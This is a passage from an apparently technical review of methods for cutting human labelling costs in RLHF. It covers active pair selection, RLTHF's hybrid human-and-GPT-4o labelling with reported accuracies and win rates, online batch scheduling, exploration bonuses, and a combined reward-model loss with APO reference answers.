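The gains on language data look modest. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 human-labelled training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, and policies trained on the selected pairs won more often than policies trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. This supports choosing pairs carefully, but the saving is far less than tenfold. Liu and colleagues caution that such designs often rely on local approximations whose accuracy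 for deep reward models remains largely unstudied.

A poor rule for choosing comparisons can waste many labels. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider methods that favour answers whose quality is uncertain but might be high. Suppose two new answers are both uncertain relative to an old one. The policy may then produce only the new answers, so the labeller keeps comparing them with each other and never learns that the old answer was better. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for exponentially many rounds. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version. A developer who already buys such comparisons for an audit could also train on them.

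### Dividing the pairs between people and models

People don't have to label every pair that needs a label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let a language model label everything and ask people only about the labels that look wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both answers in each pair.
3. The developer sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Where it disagrees most strongly, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the next most doubtful group.
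4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels it is most likely to be able to trust.
5. The process repeats for several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model then relabels the whole dataset.

This works because a reward model trained on many labels learns their general pattern, so a label that breaks the pattern stands out. The method is less likely to find errors that GPT-4o makes consistently, since those are part of the pattern.

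| | Anthropic's dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs labelled by people | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after targeted labelling | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's win rate, machine labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy's win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy's win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
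| Policy's win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are against the supervised model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. For a dataset the size of Anthropic's, which has 160,800 training pairs, 6% would be about 9,600 human labels.

An accuracy near 90% is surprisingly high for the dialogues, since Anthropic's final reward model matched its crowdworkers on at most 74% of held-out pairs. The labels Xu and colleagues used were therefore probably more consistent than the crowdworkers' original choices. If so, a developer with ordinary crowdworkers would need humans to label a larger share of the pairs.

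Without any human labels, five rounds of retraining left accuracy on the dialogues at about 75%, which agrees with other evidence that self-labelling alone achieves little. Adding human labels, but neither repeating them nor removing doubtful machine labels, left it at about 76%. With all the steps, it reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections have little effect if far more wrong labels stay in the training data.

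*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has language models label new pairs, using the guidelines written for human annotators and up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set. Human effort then goes into the guidelines and examples, and one good example can influence many machine labels. When the two kinds of label have known prices, deciding how many of each to buy is a statistical problem, and *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) works out the best allocation for a simplified model of it.

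### Labelling while the model trains

Online training needs fewer labels, but people must be available to label each batch when it is ready. In the DeepMind scheme, the models change after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take about 313 batches. The simulated annotator replied at once, but if 16 people shared each batch and spent four minutes per comparison, a batch would take 16 minutes and the whole run would include about 83 hours of waiting for labels. Those hours would have to fall within the labellers' working day, and a delay by one person could hold up everyone else.

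Larger batches are easier to organise but weaken the selection. If the heads disagree about one 20-tip sleep plan, they probably disagree about hundreds like it, so a batch chosen all at once may contain many near-duplicates. Choosing only one pair per prompt reduces this. Xu and colleagues found that several rounds of labelling beat a single round by up to 4.2 points of accuracy, but splitting the budget more finely had no clear benefit. They recommend about two batches.

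The uncertainty estimates also go out of date, because they describe the reward model and the policy as they were when the answers were selected. If a batch of labels takes a month to come back, the policy may no longer give the answers that were labelled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After a few unfavourable labels, the policy may stop producing a whole kind of answer, so the error is never discovered.

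Their remedy is to keep a running record of which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered, and to add a bonus for kinds they haven't covered. In the simplest case, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ comparisons of one kind, so 99 comparisons reduce it to a tenth. The record depends on what people have compared, not on how confident the reward model is.

Carefully chosen labels are also less reusable. When *ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two language models on the same three sets of preference pairs, the models' results differed markedly, so a set chosen to suit one model may suit its successor poorly. An audit of the reward model's accuracy still needs its own randomly chosen pairs, because the selected pairs are deliberately unusual and would give a misleading estimate.

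### Adding fresh labels to old ones and to reference answers

A small fresh set doesn't have to replace the other sources of information. A developer could train one reward model on all of them, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fresh}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}},$$

where each term is an average Bradley–Terry loss. The terms cover the old human pairs, the fresh human pairs, and APO's pairs of reference answers and policy answers. The weights matter because the fresh set is small. If 1,000 fresh pairs are simply mixed with 20,000 old ones, they make up less than 5% of the data. Repeating each four times, as Xu and colleagues did, raises that to 17%. They got worse results with no repetition and with eight repeats.

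The periodic scheme, which retrains on all labels collected so far, old and fresh, did much better than offline training. Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round.

Fresh labels could also correct APO's main weakness, its assumption that the reference answer always wins. Suppose the policy writes a new kind of plan that the old pairs don't include, and only 35% of people prefer the reference answer to it. Fresh human labels on such pairs can counteract APO's labels where the old pairs can't. If the fresh labels have four times the weight of APO's, the reward model predicts that 48% of people prefer the reference answer, so it correctly ranks the plan higher.

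The developer could choose those pairs much as RLTHF does. APO's rule is a kind of machine label, and it is suspect when the reward model scores the policy's answer above the reference. Some of these answers will be plans with invented doses that the reward model scores too highly, and others will be real improvements. APO lowers the scores of both. A person can tell them apart, so fresh labels are probably most useful for these pairs.

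The APO experiments used no fresh labels, and neither Asghari and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues added an adversarial term. Jia's game between a policy and a reward model comes closer to combining the two, because it collects new labels in every round, but the supporting proof assumes a reward model much simpler than a neural network. A direct test of the combination would give two copies of the same policy and reward model the same 1,000 fresh labels per round, and add the reference answers for only one copy.
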